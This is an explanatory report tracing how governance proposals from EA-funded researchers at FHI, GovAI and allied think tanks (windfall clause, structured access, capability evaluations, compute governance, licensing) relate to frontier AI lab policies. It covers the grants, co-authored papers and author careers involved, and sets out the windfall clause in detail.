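# Governance research ideas that became frontier AI lab policy positions

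## Who were the governance researchers, and who paid for their work?

AI governance research studies how governments, companies and other institutions make decisions about artificial intelligence, and what arrangements would help them decide well. Between 2014 and 2024, a small group of these researchers developed proposals for handling AI systems far more capable than those of the time. Many of them worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) or at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Much of their funding came from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Several of the proposals have since appeared, in whole or in part, in the policies of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This does not prove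 that the research led to the policies, since the labs had commercial and legal reasons of their own for some of them.

Five proposals make up most of this history:

- The windfall clause, which O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, set out in an FHI report, is a binding promise that a company makes in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI.
- Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them the model itself.
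- A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.
- Compute governance treats the hardware and operations that go into AI ("compute") as a point of control, for instance by applying special rules to any model whose training took more than a set number of operations.
- Licensing would oblige a developer to get government permission before building or releasing a frontier model, an option that researchers discussed in the work on frontier regulation that GovAI published in July 2023.

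A lab can take up such an idea in three ways, which place quite different burdens on it. It can write an internal rule for its own staff. The main examples are safety frameworks, documents that tie safeguards to the results of capability tests. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the number had more than doubled that year. A lab can also make a public commitment, such as the voluntary pledges that several companies gave the White House in 2023. Or it can ask a government to adopt or reject a measure, as OpenAI did when it argued for licensing before the US Senate in May 2023. An internal rule can change what engineers do day to day, though the company can usually rewrite it. A request to government changes nothing until a legislature or an agency acts, and the company may have good reason to think that neither will.

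### Why effective altruist donors took up AI

Effective altruism (EA) developed around 2010 among philosophers and donors who wanted to compare charities by how much good a given sum would do. Much of the early giving went to global health. Part of the movement applied the same reasoning to catastrophes that could kill a large share of humanity, and came to rank advanced AI among the greatest risks.

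The largest grant-maker with these views is Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Its wealth comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, as Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) noted. By October 2016, Open Philanthropy had given around $7.5 million to work on AI risk. Most of this early funding, $5.5 million, went to a technical research centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell rather than to governance work.

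Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, published the reasoning behind its grants in May 2016. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explained why the subject would get more senior staff time than any other. Karnofsky judged causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. On importance, he saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, within 20 years. He did not think a globally catastrophic accident was especially likely, but a funder who multiplies probabilities by stakes will pay for a small reduction in a small chance of a very large disaster.

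Karnofsky raised governance when he discussed how neglected the risks were. He saw only a few organisations working on them, most with connections to effective altruism and little contact with mainstream machine learning. He wanted more institutions with policy expertise to think through scenarios and to ask how "governments, corporations, and individual researchers should react", so companies were among the intended audiences from the beginning. He also saw that a funder could do harm by raising the profile of AI risk, which might bring on premature or counterproductive regulation.

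### What the field studied

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale and FHI, did more than anyone to define the subject. *Governing the AI Revolution*, an early slide talk of his, described the problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions so that advanced AI is developed and used beneficially. The work was as broad as that description. The topics Dafoe (2019) listed at a Future of Life Institute meeting ranged from privacy and fairness through labour displacement and surveillance to militarisation and strategic stability.

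GovAI was small, with five full-time researchers in 2018 and a core team that had grown to nine by 2020. In 2019 it received over 250 applications for a fellowship that took five people. Its work that year included a survey of 2,000 Americans on AI, papers on China's AI strategy, an argument that export controls are a poor tool for dual-use technology, a study of whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders, and the windfall clause. Most of these papers have no obvious counterpart in any lab's policies. The five proposals were selected with hindsight from a much larger body of work, so they make the researchers look more influential than they were.

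Dafoe took a wider view of the risks than the one usually associated with effective altruism. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020), written for readers concerned with the very long term, described three perspectives. In the "superintelligence perspective", one vastly capable system might escape human control. In the second, there is a whole ecology of AI systems and services. In the third, AI is a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity, which could shift military power or erode the value of labour without anybody being careless or malicious. Dafoe called the resulting dangers structural risks.

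The choice between these views affects whom a researcher should try to reach. Dafoe argued that if the danger is superintelligence arriving soon, the priority is to help the few groups most likely to build it have the best culture, expertise and organisation. If the danger is structural, existing political institutions matter more, and a researcher would do better to spread effort across governments and social science. He favoured a mix of both approaches.

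### The institutes and their grants

FHI, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was the oldest centre of this work. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave it $1,995,425 in general support that March, praising its researchers' "values aligned with effective altruism" and its technical collaboration with DeepMind. In July 2018 Open Philanthropy announced much larger awards of up to £13.4 million over three years, of which it eventually committed $12,250,810. Only part of this went to the governance programme; the other big items were biosecurity research and an education and training programme. Including later grants for doctoral posts and a research scholars programme, five awards on Open Philanthropy's published list total about $19.9 million.

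By its own account, GovAI began at Yale in 2016. It became an Oxford centre in 2018, housed at FHI, and left the university in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. GovAI's staff explained in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* that it left because DeepMind wanted Dafoe for a senior role and Oxford would not let him hold both posts. Its first separate grant from Open Philanthropy was $450,000 in 2020, an amount set by the Committee for Effective Altruism Support. Later Open Philanthropy awards include about $2.5 million for field-building, $3 million in 2023, $2.5 million in 2024, nearly $3 million in February 2025, and $50,532 for a "Compute Strategy Workshop". Another $2.8 million came in June 2025, according to *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*, published by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The awards total at least $15.8 million. By July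 2022 GovAI had also received over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, both smaller EA-linked funders, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

Huw Price, Jaan Tallinn and Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. It has received much less money from these sources. EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it a little over $200,000 by June 2022.

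The biggest sums went to Washington. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank led by Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists a further $38.92 million over three years. The write-up of the 2019 grant focuses on advising government, the press and other "stakeholders", with policymakers first. It also repeats Karnofsky's worry that regulating AI then "could be premature and might be harmful". Four years later GovAI was publishing on how to regulate frontier models. If the first grants and the licensing proposals were part of a single programme, the people behind it must have changed their minds about regulation in between.

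Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence policy, since August 2017, when it paid for a report by the former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig on losing control of advanced technology. The main grants came later. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* records $5,149,398 over three years in July 2022, and Good Ventures lists a follow-up grant of $8,324,325 over three years for the same work.

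RAND, which has advised the US government since the 1940s, entered this history when Matheny became its president. The grants gave him an unusual degree of personal control over the money. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes $5.5 million in April 2023 "to be spent at RAND President Jason Matheny's discretion". Three later grants came on the same terms: $10.5 million in October 2023 (Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*), $6 million in August 2024 for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*), and $2.5 million in May 2025 (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*).

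These grants to CSET, CNAS and RAND total roughly $132 million, compared with about $36 million for FHI and GovAI together, and a good part of FHI's share funded work unrelated to AI. Judging by its spending, Open Philanthropy gave higher priority to informing the US government than to supporting the Oxford researchers who wrote for the labs.

### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) made a grant directly to a lab, giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit about a year old, $30 million over three years. Karnofsky joined the board and was to oversee safety and governance work jointly with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefits to come "from our partnership with OpenAI, rather than simply from contributing funding", and above all from the chance to play a part in the lab's approach to safety and governance.

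Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), for "intensive analysis of potential future policy challenges", and for good basic research. Open Philanthropy also thought it could improve OpenAI's connections with groups such as FHI. It planned to ask later whether the partnership had made concrete differences to OpenAI's activities and whether it had changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking.

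No other document of the period states the aim of influencing a lab so plainly. It is weaker evidence that the influence worked, and two details in it count against that conclusion. OpenAI made the first approach, asking about funding for safety research. The two sides had also converged, before the grant, on a question that matters for structured access. At its launch OpenAI had stressed distributing AI broadly, whereas Open Philanthropy thought that keeping some breakthroughs secure might be important. OpenAI had since published material consistent with the second view, and Open Philanthropy was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". When a funder picks a partner for its shared values, the two are going to agree later whether or not the money has any effect.

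According to the disclosures, the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario and Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

### The route from research to companies

Dafoe's 2020 essay gives the most developed account of how governance research might have an effect. He contrasts a "product model", which values research for its written answers, with a "field building model", in which most of the value lies in what the work does for the people doing it. He roughly guesses that the papers themselves account for only about a fifth of the value, and that the rest comes from expertise, prestige, a wider network, and training and jobs for junior researchers. He thinks plans written many years ahead are almost certain to fail, and that the important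 thing when decisions come will be having competent people with "trusted access to those who have power 'in the room'".

If he was right, most of the influence would show up in who advised the labs and whom they hired, and a search for copied proposals would miss it. The theory is hard to test. A lab may hire a researcher because it already agrees with her, in which case the hire did not cause the policy.

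Open Philanthropy's follow-up questions for its 2017 grant to FHI included how the institute's "collaborations with industrial AI labs" were going. It also listed limited experience of policy analysis and advocacy among FHI's weaknesses. The following year, GovAI reported that its team had joined three working groups of the Partnership on AI, a body that large technology companies had set up with civil society groups. It also reported that Bostrom had attended an "AGI Weekend" hosted by Sam Altman of OpenAI.

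GovAI now says it aims to help "decision-makers in government and industry" through published research and bespoke analysis for particular clients. It counts input to frontier companies' safety and security frameworks among its results, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the places its alumni have worked. GovAI is describing its own impact to donors and applicants, and it does not specify which passages of which frameworks it affected. Still, the description establishes that GovAI had contact with frontier companies about their frameworks and regards such contact as part of its job.

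Contact of this kind raises a question about independence. After moving to DeepMind, Dafoe stayed on as chair of GovAI's advisory board. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* acknowledged that this arrangement needed careful attention. Final decisions rested with the new director, Ben Garfinkel. The institutes also had people in common. By 2024, GovAI's listed board of directors included Helen Toner of CSET, Tasha McCauley of RAND and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. So when several organisations recommended the same measure in these years, their recommendations were not always independent.

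### Money from elsewhere

The label "EA-funded" fits some of these institutes much better than others, and how well it fits varies by year. When Open Philanthropy made its first general grant to FHI in 2017, most of the institute's income came from academic grants, and its funders included the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust. GovAI noted in 2020 that the research council was still supporting the governance team. One GovAI collaboration, with the political scientist Baobao Zhang, received $250,000 from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Templeton World Charity Foundation, which has roots outside the EA movement, backed a CSER project on extreme risks from technology, described in the foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. RAND was founded half a century before the movement began, and gifts from EA funders are a small part of its budget.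 The label fits CSET better, since CSET calls Open Philanthropy its main funder and puts its total funds for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million, though it also thanks the Hewlett Foundation.

A grant to an institute is poor evidence of what its staff believe. Open Philanthropy did note when it saw shared values, as with FHI's researchers, and it thought Matheny broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. But the founding team he hired with Open Philanthropy's $55 million also included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology and a former deputy chief scientist from the Department of Homeland Security, and their biographies in the grant write-up mention no connection with effective altruism.

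## What do the jointly written papers show?

Jointly written papers are better evidence of contact between the researchers and the labs than grants are, because they name people who worked on the same text and give their employers. Three are especially relevant. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed how criminals, terrorists and governments could misuse AI, and suggested, among many other things, that developers might offer some capabilities through a central service and keep the code private. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) called on developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Two months later, in July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) laid out options for government oversight that included registration and licences. All three papers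 list lab employees as authors, though in very different proportions.

### Who signed

The 2018 report has 26 authors. Seven worked at FHI, four at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and three at OpenAI: Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei. Helen Toner was at Open Philanthropy, which by then was funding both FHI and OpenAI. The others came from CNAS, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), the security company Endgame and several universities. *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018) counts 14 institutions in all. The names are listed in order of contribution. Clark is third and Toner fourth, so both probably did a good deal of the work, while Amodei, now the best-known person on the list, is last.

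*Model evaluation for extreme risks* is much closer to a company paper. Thirteen of its 21 authors worked at a lab. Ten were at Google DeepMind, including the lead author, Toby Shevlane; two were at OpenAI (Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo); and Clark had moved to Anthropic. The other eight included Markus Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

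*Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, eight of whom list an AI company as an affiliation. Four list OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm. A ninth, Yonadav Shavit, lists Harvard but worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI.

Eight is a generous count, because Gillian Hadfield listed OpenAI after three institutions in Toronto and only five people gave OpenAI or Google DeepMind as their sole employer. But the count also understates OpenAI's part in the paper. The footnotes credit Anderljung, Leung and Cullen O'Keefe with the fullest contribution, which covered writing, research, convening and setting the direction. Leung and O'Keefe worked at OpenAI.

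| Employer on the title page | February 2018 | May 2023 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| FHI or GovAI | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| University of Cambridge | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Others | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| Total | 26 | 21 | 24 |

The table counts each author once, under the highest row that applies. Endgame's two authors and Shavit are under "Others". Nobody from Meta co-wrote any of the papers. Nobody from Anthropic co-wrote the one on regulation, although its authors thank Clark for comments.

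The lists contain 71 signatures from 58 people. Twelve people signed more than one paper:

- Shahar Avin of Cambridge signed all three.
- Clark, Garfinkel, Allan Dafoe and Sebastian Farquhar signed in 2018 and in May 2023.
- Miles Brundage signed in 2018 and in July 2023.
- Anderljung, Leung, Lewis Ho, Noam Kolt, Divya Siddarth and Jess Whittlestone signed both papers of 2023.

Only six of the 26 authors from 2018 were listed again five years later, so the papers were not all written by one fixed group. Three of the six (Dafoe, Farquhar and Brundage) had left FHI for a lab in the meantime. Clark had changed labs, while Avin and Garfinkel were still at research institutes.

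The author lists don't show all of the contact. Shevlane and colleagues cite a 2020 report on ways to verify AI developers' claims, which had 59 authors. Sixteen of them also co-wrote at least one of the three papers, including Leung, O'Keefe and Anderljung, none of whom had co-written the 2018 paper. In their acknowledgements, Shevlane and colleagues thank four people who later co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. Anderljung and colleagues thank four of the May authors, along with Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy.

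### How the papers were written

The 2018 report grew out of "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", a workshop held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Brundage, then at FHI, and Avin chaired it under Chatham House rules, which allow people to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it. The first day had talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, followed by group discussions of threats and defences. On the second day a smaller group voted on which measures seemed useful and tractable, so that the report could concentrate on those. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to all the attendees and other specialists.

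Brundage and colleagues name 36 participants, seven of whom worked at AI companies: three at DeepMind, two at OpenAI, one at Google and one at Microsoft Research. Sixteen participants became authors, but none of the three from DeepMind did, so the title page doesn't show that DeepMind staff heard and discussed the same ideas. A title page also lists where people worked at publication, which may not be where they worked when they formed their views. Page, for example, attended as an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism but was at OpenAI by the time the report came out a year later.

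Brundage and colleagues warn that not everyone at the workshop necessarily endorsed all the findings, and that many disagreements remained even among the co-authors. Some participants thought the biggest threat from AI was the concentration of power in a few organisations. Brundage and colleagues limited the report to direct malicious use, which left that threat outside its scope. They do mention it as an objection to their own idea of central access, which would put more AI services in the hands of a few providers.

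*Model evaluation for extreme risks* drew on an online discussion of its topic and a one-day workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities, both held in February 2023. Leung organised the workshop with two colleagues while she was at OpenAI, so a lab employee was helping to bring the field together on this subject months before the paper appeared.

The authors held a workshop on a draft of *Frontier AI Regulation* and count taking part in it as a contribution, alongside writing, editing, research and detailed feedback, so some of the 24 listed authors may have contributed little more than good comments. According to the title page, a listed author may disagree with some of the claims, and signing the paper does not commit an author's employer to any of them.

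Replying online to a critic who found the proposals timid, Anderljung wrote that the paper's main value and goal, in his mind, lay in "pulling together a somewhat broad coalition of authors from many different organizations" to make the case for regulating frontier models. He accepted that having many co-authors often weakens the recommendations, but thought the coalition was worth it. He believed the world would need stronger versions of what the paper proposed. He added that calls for regulation can backfire when they come loudly from industry, because people may suspect ulterior motives.

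If the purpose was to form a coalition, the author list is part of the paper's argument, because it shows that people from several labs, universities and think tanks could put their names to the same text. Their agreement is a poor guide to what any one of them would have written alone. At least one lead author wanted more than the paper asked for, so the text may understate what the researchers wanted.

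### Where the authors went

The careers of ten authors show how far the groups mixed. Brundage went from FHI to OpenAI. According to *Miles Brundage*, a profile from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), he led OpenAI's teams on policy research and on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that he left in October 2024. In January 2026 he announced a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to press for outside audits of frontier models. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported its message that AI companies should not be the judges of their own work.

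Leung is thanked in the 2018 report but is not one of its authors. She helped found GovAI at FHI and was later governance lead at OpenAI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025) reported that she joined what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in October 2023. She became its chief technology officer, and since August 2025 has also advised the Prime Minister. She reports directly to him and to the technology secretary, according to the government notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*.

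| Author | Early role | Later roles |
|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | FHI (2018) | OpenAI, until October 2024; AVERI (2026) |
| Allan Dafoe | FHI and Yale (2018) | Google DeepMind (2023) |
| Jade Leung | Co-founder of GovAI at FHI | OpenAI; UK AI Security Institute since October 2023; Prime Minister's AI adviser since 2025 |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Co-author of FHI's windfall clause report (2020) | OpenAI (2023) |
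| Toby Shevlane | GovAI researcher at Oxford | Google DeepMind (2023) |
| Jack Clark | OpenAI (2018) | Anthropic (2023) |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI (2018) | Co-founder of Anthropic (2021) |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy (2018) | OpenAI's board (2021–2023); CSET (2024) |
| Ben Garfinkel | FHI (2018) | Director of GovAI |
| Sebastian Farquhar | FHI (2018) | Google DeepMind (2023) |

Six of the ten did governance research at or for FHI or GovAI and then took jobs at a lab. We can't generalize from that proportion to all governance researchers, because these ten are prominent people whose careers are interesting precisely because of such moves. The seven 2018 authors from FHI are a slightly fairer sample, and three of them listed a lab as their employer in 2023.

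A job at a lab gives a researcher access, but their influence depends on the post. Leung and Brundage led governance teams, so they were well placed to bring in ideas from their earlier work, though that didn't guarantee a lab would adopt them. Brundage ran policy research at OpenAI for years and now campaigns from outside for independent audits. OpenAI presumably had not gone as far on audits as he wanted.

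Some co-authors later moved into government and advocacy. Justin Bullock, who also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, is now vice-president of policy at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), according to its *Team* page. Leung is in the British government, so a lab that changes its practice at officials' request could be responding indirectly to the same researchers.

### What experts said labs should do

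GovAI also tried to measure agreement directly. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Fifty-one (55.4%) replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023, taking a median of 11 minutes.

On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. The average score across all statements was 1.39. The five statements with the most support were that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits of their models, restrict how people can use powerful models, and pay for red teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses. Of the 51 respondents, 50 (98%) agreed with each one.

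Support was weaker for measures that would restrict a lab's choice of what to build or release, or oblige it to tell others in advance:

| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 |
| Pause development if a model proves dangerous enough | 1.6 |
| Deploy powerful models in stages | 1.3 |
| Consider offering powerful models only through an interface | 1.2 |
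| Register large training runs with a state body | 1.1 |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 0.9 |
| Avoid releasing models far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 0.4 |

Even the lowest score is above zero, but Schuett and colleagues suspect that agreement was higher because the statements were very general. For instance, the statements did not say when a lab should start a practice, so one person could have agreed with starting now and another with starting close to AGI. The statement on interfaces was worded more softly than the others (labs should "strongly consider" the practice) and would probably have scored lower with stronger wording.

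People who worked at labs were more supportive than the other groups, with an average of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics, a statistically significant difference. But they were less supportive of two of the more burdensome measures. Lab staff rated notifying a state body before deployment at 0.5, while academics rated it at 1.5 and civil society at 1.0. Lab staff rated pausing at 1.4, while the others rated it at 1.9. With 25 respondents from labs and 13 in each of the other groups, neither gap was statistically significant, but both are in the direction one would expect from people whose employers would have to carry out the measures.

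The people surveyed were close to those who wrote the papers. *New Survey* lists the 33 respondents who agreed to be named. Twelve had signed, or would soon sign, at least one of the three papers. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, three had ties to Open Philanthropy, and one, Jason Matheny, was at RAND. Anderljung, Garfinkel and Jonas Schuett, three of the survey's seven authors, also signed at least one of the 2023 papers. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they knew when choosing whom to invite, but argued that the field was small enough for the 92 they invited to include many of its leading experts.

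Outside reviewers raised the same concern two years later. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, summarised two reviews for The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research. Both reviewers rated the survey highly. One warned that it over-represented people already worried about safety, and that agreement in principle does not show how people would handle real trade-offs. The other, quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, pointed out that some statements came from the labs' own practices, so the labs were partly endorsing what they already did.

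The second objection does more to weaken the survey as evidence of influence. Schuett and colleagues drew their statements from current lab practices, labs' plans, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts. Testing for dangerous capabilities was already a lab practice, because OpenAI had commissioned such tests for GPT-4. Labs that did more of this testing after May 2023 were therefore following a list based partly on their own behaviour. The survey is good evidence that these ideas were uncontroversial among people close to the labs by spring 2023, but it cannot show who came up with them.

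### Which way the influence ran

The jointly written papers show signs that labs influenced the research. Two of the three main contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* were OpenAI employees at the time, and a Google DeepMind employee led the work on *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. If Google DeepMind later follows that paper's advice, it will be following advice that its own staff did most to write. Some ideas may still have started with researchers and then been picked up by labs, but the contact between the two groups would look much the same whichever way the influence ran.

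The papers also drew on existing practice. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues described central access as a model that industry was increasingly adopting for services such as image recognition. Shevlane and colleagues cited tests already done on GPT-4 and Claude. Schuett and colleagues sketched a simple model of how governance measures become law, in which companies experiment, best practices emerge from those experiments, standards bodies write them down, and legislators adopt the standards. In that account, researchers do useful work by collecting and refining what companies try, rather than by inventing it.

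A third possibility is that neither side persuaded the other. Many of these people had read the same books, attended the same workshops and worried about the same risks before any of them joined a lab. Their joint papers could therefore reflect conclusions they reached independently, though someone who saw only the title page might take the papers as evidence of influence.

Co-authorship also reveals little about the companies as organisations. A policy researcher can sign a paper that her chief executive has never read, and the disclaimer on *Frontier AI Regulation* was there partly to make that possible. A company may let staff sign because a signature doesn't commit the company to anything. The title pages do establish that particular people inside a lab knew an idea in some detail by a certain date, which rules out the claim that the labs had never heard of the research.

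### Five tests of influence

To learn more, we have to ask of each proposal separately what else would be true if the research had made a difference. Five tests help with this, but all of them can mislead.

1. **Timing.** The idea should appear in the research before the company adopts it. Publication dates are an imperfect guide, because drafts circulate for months. OpenAI asked the US Senate for licensing in May 2023, two months before *Frontier AI Regulation* came out, but two of its employees were among that paper's main authors and may well have been working on it at the time.

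2. **Matching text.** A company document that repeats an unusual definition, number or sequence of steps from a paper is much better evidence than one that shares its general theme. "Test models before release" could come from anywhere. A match is weaker evidence if the same person worked on both documents, since it may then show only that she had not changed her mind.

3. **People who moved.** Someone who developed the idea should have been at the company, in a post with some say over the matter, before the company decided. The lab may, however, have hired that person because it already agreed.

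4. **Credit given by the company.** A lab may cite the research in its policy or thank the researchers. This is the most direct evidence available, though companies also have reasons to be generous, because a citation to Oxford research makes a commercial decision look principled. Silence proves little, as corporate policies often have few references.

5. **Lack of a rival source.** The idea should be hard to explain by profit, by legal pressure or by older practice elsewhere. Red teaming is a good example of one that fails. Brundage and colleagues recommended exploring it for AI in 2018 and labs now do it routinely, but they presented it themselves as a common tool of military and cybersecurity practice, and any competent security team at a lab would have known about it.

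The fifth test deserves the most weight, because a measure can easily pass the others by chance in such a small field. For almost any safety measure that a lab adopted after 2020, there is an earlier paper on the subject, and often a former FHI researcher on the lab's staff. Those two facts are weak evidence of influence if the measure also saved the company money or kept its models away from competitors. They are much stronger evidence when the company had no obvious reason of its own to act and the details of the measure match a particular proposal.

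## Has any lab adopted the windfall clause?

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. A secret signature seems unlikely, because much of the benefit to a company would come from publicity. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both made promises about sharing AI wealth, and some of these resemble parts of the proposal.

### From Bostrom's book to a worked-out scheme

Nick Bostrom described such a clause in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A company's shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and everything above it would go to humanity in equal shares. Bostrom thought the promise would cost almost nothing because any particular company was so unlikely to reach the ceiling. He suggested that it could begin as a voluntary moral commitment and later become law.

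Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe worked out the windfall clause in detail in a 2020 report. At least one lab, OpenAI, knew the proposal well and was close to the project from the start. It helped fund the work, along with Open Philanthropy and the European Research Council, and the report lists an OpenAI contact address for O'Keefe, the lead author.

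"The Windfall Clause" is mainly concerned that AI might replace most human labour while a few companies collect the proceeds. It does not object to taxing those companies, but it doubts that any government would tax AI profits and spend the money worldwide, since national taxes mostly benefit that country's citizens. A private contract could benefit people in every country. The paper presents the idea tentatively and is "not very confident" that companies ought to adopt it, all things considered.

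### How the clause would work

The amount a company owes depends on its annual pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues use 1% of GWP as a rough threshold for a windfall. They chose a share over a fixed sum because AI might make the economy so much larger that a profit that looks enormous today would be ordinary.

They offer one set of brackets as an illustration. It works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket:

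| Annual profits as a share of GWP | Share of those profits owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The calculation has three steps:

1. The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion, which is 0.1% of GWP.
2. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion.
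3. It owes 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the company's profits. *The Windfall Clause* found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, so Apple would have owed nothing. Only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had profits in the 1% bracket.

The 1% bracket has practical purposes. It requires about what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and a company that has made small payments for years will find it harder to claim later that it never meant to be bound. Recipients can also practise handling the money while the sums are small.

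O'Keefe and colleagues left the choice of recipients open and sketched three possibilities. A "Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund" would have experts make grants to the most cost-effective projects. A "Windfall Trust" would hold the money for every living person equally. An "AI for Good Fund" would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. In each case the recipient would be a separate body with a contractual right to the money, so it could sue if the company didn't pay.

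*The Windfall Clause* also lists variants. In one that is relevant to what the labs did later, a company could promise to issue new shares to a nonprofit, instead of paying cash, once the company's profits or market value passed a certain level.

### Why US law would probably allow it

A company's directors have to act in its interests, so a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars looks legally doubtful. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where a large share of major American corporations are registered. Its courts allow directors to make "reasonable" charitable gifts, using the limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A company far enough into the clause's 20% bracket would exceed that limit.

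*The Windfall Clause* argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company made it, and compares it to stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005 that eventually brought him over $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for a company worth about $100 million, but nobody could know in 2005 how much the options would be worth.

*The Windfall Clause* then estimates the clause's expected cost. If a company has a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards, and it discounts future costs at 10% a year, the promise costs it about $649 million today, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. This estimate is low because the formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method, which divides by 1.1, gives about $1.08 billion. A very large company could afford either amount.

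This defence works only while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that the promise would be expensive for a company with a clear prospect of enormous profits, so they considered the project urgent.

### Could a company get out of it?

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss several ways for a company to avoid paying. It might book its profits in a subsidiary that hadn't signed, but the contract could count the profits of the whole group. It might pay the money out as dividends first, but a company may lawfully pay dividends only from what is left after its debts, and a windfall payment would be a debt. It might also sell its AI to a company that hadn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing by selling for less than the full value.

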